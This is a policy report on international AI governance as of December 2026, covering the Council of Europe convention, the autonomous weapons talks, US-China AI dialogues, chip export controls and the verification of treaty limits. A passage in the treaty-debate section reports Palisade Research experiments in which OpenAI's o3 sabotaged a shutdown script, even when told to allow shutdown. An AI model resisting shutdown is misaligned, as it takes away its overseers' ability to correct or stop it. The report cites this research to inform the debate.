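No AI-specific international agreement had entered into force by early December 2026, so the United States has had none to leave. It has signed one convention that is not yet in force, opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, and begun talks with China that have produced promises but no published limits.

### The Council of Europe convention

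The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024). No particular country has to ratify, so the United States cannot block it.

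The European Union ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU has 27 member countries, but its ratification counts only once. It does not count towards the required three Council of Europe member states because the EU is not a member of the Council. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

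Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on work by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests reasons for the delay. Ratification may require parliamentary votes and new laws. Governments may also be wary of a conference of parties that would interpret their duties, especially while their competitors have not accepted the same duties.

The United States took part in the negotiations and signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden. It has not ratified the convention, and the Dutch register does not show that it has renounced its signature. It therefore still has a signatory's duty not to defeat the convention's purpose.

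That duty is narrow because the convention has wide exemptions. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would not normally apply to a powerful new model until the company that trained it released it.

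Parties to the convention must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The United States and some other governments had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies. Norway has chosen to apply the full rules to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

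Each party to the convention must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that. The convention provides no international inspectors. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Only some of these weapons use AI.

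Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they agreed to restrict landmines in 1996. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and takes decisions by consensus. Before its review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether the instrument should be binding.

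Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

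On 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. The expert group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026.

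American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and have preferred non-binding guidance to a new treaty. Those laws apply, but they contain no specific limit on how much a weapon may do without a person. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, as revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban the weapons.

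The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states. The United States voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 it voted against one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi, and 164 countries voted in favour. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another, and the International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states supporting its call to negotiate an instrument.

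### Declarations on military AI

The United States has been more willing to support political declarations. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by late 2024. They promised, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, test it thoroughly, and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. Russia and China did not endorse it. The declaration has no inspectors, and each government judges its own compliance.

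A separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has also issued statements. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

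### Summit statements

The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 mostly concern civilian AI. At the first, held at Bletchley Park, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and promised to cooperate on the risks. The United States also backed the statements from the Seoul summit in May 2024.

In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a more specific promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This is the closest any of the summits has come to limiting what a leading developer may build. But the promise is voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body can enforce them.

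The Trump administration refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. A year later, the United States joined China and more than 80 other countries and organisations in endorsing a declaration at the New Delhi summit. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit.

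### The United Nations and American policy

In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies. A scientific panel of 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, will publish yearly assessments of AI's risks, opportunities and effects. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance will let governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. Its first two meetings are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can make rules or carry out inspections.

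The United States opposed even this panel. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. Kratsios had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

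President Trump repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. He described AI as almost entirely positive, with some dangers that needed care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He then said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he opposed regulation because it could harm innovation.

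### Talks between the United States and China

The Trump administration has been readier to deal with China directly. Biden and President Xi Jinping had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither side's official account of the meeting mentioned technology issues. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue the following week, however. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

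In September Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each government would have to share. Trump also ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and intended to stay ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

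On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would not oblige either country to test a model or to hold back one that failed.

Reports differ on what Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official accounts support a weaker description. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and said that, according to China's account, the two sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. Global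 Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

The most specific promise comes from the American side. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He did not define a major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders also issued a separate joint declaration with President Putin on nuclear risks the same day.

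### Who is bound

| Instrument | Who can join and how it takes effect | Legal status in December 2026 | Verification | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Five ratifications, three from member states; others can join later by invitation | Treaty, not in force | National oversight bodies and reports | Signed 2024; not ratified |
| UN autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties, by consensus | No instrument yet; two-year mandate | None agreed | Opposed a mandate for binding rules |
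| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | Any state can endorse | Political promise | None | Launched it |
| REAIM statements, 2023–2026 | Any participating state can endorse | Political promise | None | Endorsed 2023 and 2024, not 2026 |
| AI summit statements, 2023–2026 | Governments choose whether to endorse | Political promise | None | Endorsed all but Paris 2025 |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Assembly appoints experts; all UN members can attend the dialogue | Advisory | None | Voted against the panel's members |
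| US–China talks, 2026 | Two governments | Political understandings; no treaty | None announced | Takes part; rejects a slowdown |

None of these instruments yet binds any state to a treaty obligation on AI, apart from the limited duty of signatories to the Council of Europe convention. They also set no legal limit on the size or abilities of the models that a leading developer may build.

The binding rules that developers face come from domestic or European law. The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not cap what the models can do. American export controls restrict Chinese developers more directly, by limiting the computing power they can obtain. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department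 extended those controls to cover remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, and nothing announced at the summit changed the rule.

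## Which treaty pattern could an AI agreement follow?

American export controls on advanced chips already resemble part of the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries that control a scarce material deny it to others. Some proposals for an AI treaty build on that resemblance and follow the NPT. Others would have the United States and China check each other's compliance, as Washington and Moscow did under START I. Some opponents of autonomous weapons want a treaty like the ban on landmines, which a coalition made without the leading military powers.

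### Chips and fissile material

A regime like the NPT needs an ingredient that every dangerous project uses, few suppliers make and inspectors can track. For nuclear weapons, this ingredient is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core. The closest counterpart for AI is specialised chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a handful of companies control the supply of AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. China has begun to develop its own supply chain, so this control will probably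 weaken.

Two earlier proposals would control chips by treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would forbid states to develop AI systems using more than a set amount of computing power. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and other chip-making countries create an agency like the IAEA. Operators would report their computing totals to the agency, which could lower the permitted limit as algorithms improved. As in the NPT's exchange of civilian technology for restraint, members would get technical help, while outsiders would lose access to the best chips.

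A country that supplies chips can restrict their use abroad without a treaty, as the US did with its licensing rule of November 2026. Chinese companies that could not import certain chips had been renting the same computing power from data centres abroad. A company now needs a licence to supply chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

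Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the rule also covers training a model for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, because American officials consider diversion from those countries more likely. The United States could restrict imports from a country that tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

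The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill that would have given it authority over that service (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Even if the rule survives, it matches only the supply-control half of the NPT. It places no limit on American training, offers China nothing in return for restraint and relies on companies' records of their customers instead of international inspectors. A closer precedent is CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries coordinated their embargo on the communist bloc. Washington also treats chips partly as ordinary goods. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced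 a presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. The NPT bans nuclear exports without safeguards and gives suppliers no such discretion.

### Open models and cheaper training

Control over chips is worth less once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then copy and run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, which it reportedly trained for under $6 million. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud service offered the model to customers within days or weeks, according to Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They add that DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 on the outputs of Western models. If so, a developer can benefit from another country's chips without buying or renting them. (Anthropic's model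 Claude largely wrote this section of the article, as its first footnote discloses.)

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published models. Their proposed treaty would let people keep using these models and would limit only the amount of further training they receive.

Better algorithms weaken chip controls more gradually. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite, and the transformer design behind modern language models may alone have cut it about sevenfold. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall that fast. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the most their treaty would allow for training one model. If the threefold trend continued for two years, the same chips could produce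 an equally capable model in about 81 days (730 divided by nine).

A regime based on chips would therefore have to keep lowering its limits or restrict research into better algorithms. Otherwise, it would work only temporarily. It could also be as unequal as the NPT. If the United States and China continued training ever stronger models while denying chips to everyone else, they would have fewer competitors but would still be racing each other.

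### What rivals could count

START I worked because the United States and the Soviet Union could count missiles and bombers, wanted limits on them and could tolerate the inspections. In an AI agreement, the parties could count chips, data centres and large training runs.

Data centres with 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inside a known data centre, inspectors could distinguish training from running a finished model, because training requires the chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips so that only running finished models was practical. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,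 Scher compared the verified closure of a data centre to the decommissioning of nuclear weapons under START.

Inspectors could not count ideas for better algorithms, copies of a model, or small research projects on ordinary computers. They also have no reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can check, while AI has no equivalent test for detecting harm in advance. The amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for danger, as launchers were for warheads in SALT I. Limiting it would leave a similar gap, because developers could give finished models more computing time to reason, which can improve their results without a new training run.

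### Baker's study of nuclear verification

Whether states could verify limits on AI depends partly on what verification they have accepted before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws its evidence from non-proliferation treaties, American agreements with Moscow and nuclear test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure, though weaker, earlier systems did fail, including IAEA inspections in Iraq before 1991.

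This record is encouraging but limited. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems, but undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

Baker then compares the obstacles to verifying AI training with those that nuclear negotiators overcame. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. Inspections would be expensive, but Baker's rough calculations put their direct cost at or below what states already accept for non-proliferation, if the rules cover only intensive AI development in data centres. Governments would lack the legal powers and experience for intrusive inspections, but the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

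The conclusion holds only if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without exposing the owner's data or software, and governments set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip mechanisms able to withstand a state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Baker also leaves open whether governments would want an agreement.

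### How inspections could expose secrets

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines which technologies states can control by comparing 24 military technologies on two features: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Civilian nuclear plants look much like military ones, so the IAEA has to inspect them closely. States could tolerate these inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces or the rest of its industry.

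AI is difficult to control by treaty because military software may look the same as civilian software, and because both the armed forces and ordinary businesses use AI for many purposes. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both traits in a "dead zone" where agreements have almost always failed, as superpower talks on anti-satellite weapons did. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

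This objection is stronger against limits on military AI than against a limit on training. If a treaty capped every large training run, inspectors would not need to know whether a model was military or civilian. But they would still enter data centres that serve companies, intelligence agencies and armed forces at once, so inspections could still expose secrets.

### Advance warning of large training runs

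*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest agreement. The United States and China would tell each other before starting any training run above an agreed size, and would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs above that size. Both could continue developing AI as fast as they liked. AI companies and data centres would keep records that they could not alter undetected. A body run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if it found a discrepancy. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and how to respond.

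An agreement to give advance warning depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected lasting dominance would lose by warning its rival. Giving warning would not require the slowdown that President Trump has ruled out, but his government is confident of its lead and may see little reason to share its plans.

Daley mainly worries about a spiral of secrecy and doubt. To check a training run, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily their owner uses them. The same facts could reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. A government that feared this would release less data. The other side would then have more doubt about its compliance and demand more access. AI tools that analyse the records could make both problems worse, since they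 would detect more cheating and extract more secrets, including from data stored years earlier.

Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. Opponents of the ban also emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, although this was difficult. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to emphasise remote possibilities of cheating too.

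Daley recommends that the two countries start testing methods before negotiating. They would measure what each method detects and what it reveals, and the inspected country could check what information left the site. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and AI is changing too quickly for that. Detection would also have to happen during training, because once a developer has finished and copied a model, it is too late for rivals to prevent the violation.

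### A coalition on autonomous weapons

A coalition treaty does not need the leading developers' consent, but its members must have something to give up, and their example must influence outsiders. Wan and colleagues, the Uppsala team that counted oversight provisions in past treaties, recommend this approach for autonomous weapons. Their model is the Oslo Process of 2007 and 2008, which produced the ban on cluster munitions. The states agreed on their goal before negotiations began, set a two-year deadline and included civil society groups. They also allowed decisions by vote, so no single state could block a treaty the way one can in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

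The large majorities for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons suggest that many states might support an agreement. If the talks in Geneva failed, a coalition would have a reason to negotiate elsewhere.

Wan and colleagues argue that the cluster munitions ban damaged the reputations of countries that use the weapons, and that standards tend to spread. The evidence for this is mixed. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. The ban did not prevent these decisions, though it probably made them more embarrassing.

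An autonomous weapon would also be harder to stigmatise than a landmine. A mine is recognisable, and its victims and their doctors usually know what caused the injury. But the same drone may attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software, so a government accused of breaking the rule could say that an operator had approved the strike. A coalition could more easily ban particular uses that leave evidence, such as attacks on people by weapons that no operator can recall.

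### Stigma and frontier AI

A coalition treaty on the most advanced AI models would face a larger problem, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Countries without such developers would give up little by banning these models, much like the members of the nuclear weapons ban. The mine ban influenced some countries that did not join, partly because their armies could manage with other weapons. Advanced AI has no comparable substitute, and companies and governments expect to use it across the economy.

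Smaller powers have some leverage that the founders of the mine ban lacked. The Netherlands is home to ASML, Taiwan to TSMC, and South Korea to two of the main makers of fast memory. If the three countries acted together, they could slow chip production everywhere. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, and all three would be cutting off some of their most valuable exports. They are more likely to use their position to gain a say in an agreement led by Washington and Beijing than to impose an agreement of their own.

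Stigma might have more effect on researchers than on governments. The top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep the respect of their peers. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some especially dangerous experiments. But the Asilomar scientists all recognised the hazards, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger and can earn a great deal by continuing.

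### A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their draft combines a bargain between the United States and China with NPT-style pressure on every other country. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe building it with present methods would probably lead to human extinction, and argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary.

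The draft forbids using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit for new models, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train.

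None of the treaty's 15 articles specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it takes effect, although several deadlines run from that date. In practice, the treaty could not work without the United States and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and the council's members would pay the regular budget. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing every training run above 10²² operations. A low ratification threshold like the Chemical Weapons Convention's would therefore be useless unless both countries ratified.

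**Verification.** Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Members would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and interview researchers, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers.

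The Executive Council would have to approve any challenge inspection of a suspicious site by consensus, and the country would then have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the right to do. Either could also block a finding that it had violated the treaty. Each country's intelligence agencies would continue to watch the other country independently and might still detect cheating, but the treaty's own procedures would provide no way to act on it.

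Non-members could not legally buy advanced chips or chip-making machines from members without special permission, but they could rent computing power from members under supervision. If there were credible evidence that any country or group was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain any attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

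These provisions go well beyond the NPT, which does not authorise attacks on anyone. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another, but a treaty cannot take away an outsider's right to defend itself. The draft bases the attacks on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though many lawyers deny that this right covers a threat that has not yet materialised. It also cites the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, although that attack ended inspections there.

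A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues included these conditions because North Korea had left the NPT and built a bomb. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting them, or anyone enforcing them against either country.

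MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft soon. It suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The next steps would be secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, with verified limits only after those. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 resembles an early step in this sequence, and Daley's proposal resembles a later one.

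### The case against an AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should not start down this path. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank long sceptical of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up.

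Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, which shared civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, ended up helping some countries' weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny chips, software and expertise to their adversaries instead, and to develop AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over key supplies will last five to ten years.

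*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks and crisis channels but opposes any binding limit. It cites Japan's open exit from the naval treaties, after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets around the limits, and secret Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute expects both kinds of defection to be possible with AI, because AI has no measure comparable to a warship's tonnage and permitted research looks the same as forbidden research.

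These precedents are weaker than they look. Japan's notice of withdrawal gave its rivals time to respond, and the failure of a convention without inspectors is little evidence of how an agreement with inspectors would fare.

Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors cannot monitor computing power, yet their own policy requires the United States to track chips, cloud services and "the chips already in the wild" around the world. They could reply that export controls are useful even if some chips get through, while a treaty could fail because of one hidden project. They admit that present controls leak badly. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. But a government that tracked chips better to enforce export controls would also make a treaty easier to verify.

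Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would gain more from a slowdown is stronger. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. They think the lead is worth little, because a Chinese company could catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone, and because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence once it exists. Dodge and Hochberg share some of this worry. They cite experiments by Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such models is very important, but they want the United States to build them faster.

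The disagreement is therefore more about what the winner of the race would get than about treaties. If the first country to build much more powerful AI could control it, a treaty would require the leader to give up an enormous advantage, and each side would have a strong motive to cheat. If nobody could control it, each side would have good reason to make concessions in return for its rival's restraint and to accept inspections that exposed some secrets. The least demanding way to prepare for the second possibility is to develop verification methods now, which would not commit either country to a limit.

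### Features that decide the fit

Large training runs would be best governed by a verified agreement between the United States and China, with chip controls to slow everyone else. A coalition is more likely to succeed in regulating particular uses of autonomous weapons, because the rule would still serve its purpose if one country refused to join.

| Feature | NPT | START I | Mine Ban Treaty | Frontier AI |
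|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | Five nuclear powers and dozens of potential ones | Two main powers | More than 50 past producers | Two leading countries; more as training gets cheaper |
| Visibility | Low without inspectors | High for silos and bombers; low for warheads | Low | High for large data centres; low for software and small clusters |
| Civilian value | High but narrow | Low, mainly space launch | None | Very high and widespread |
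| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
| Harm one outsider could do | Severe, though deterrence limits it | Small unless its arsenal is large | Mostly local | Disputed; possibly global |
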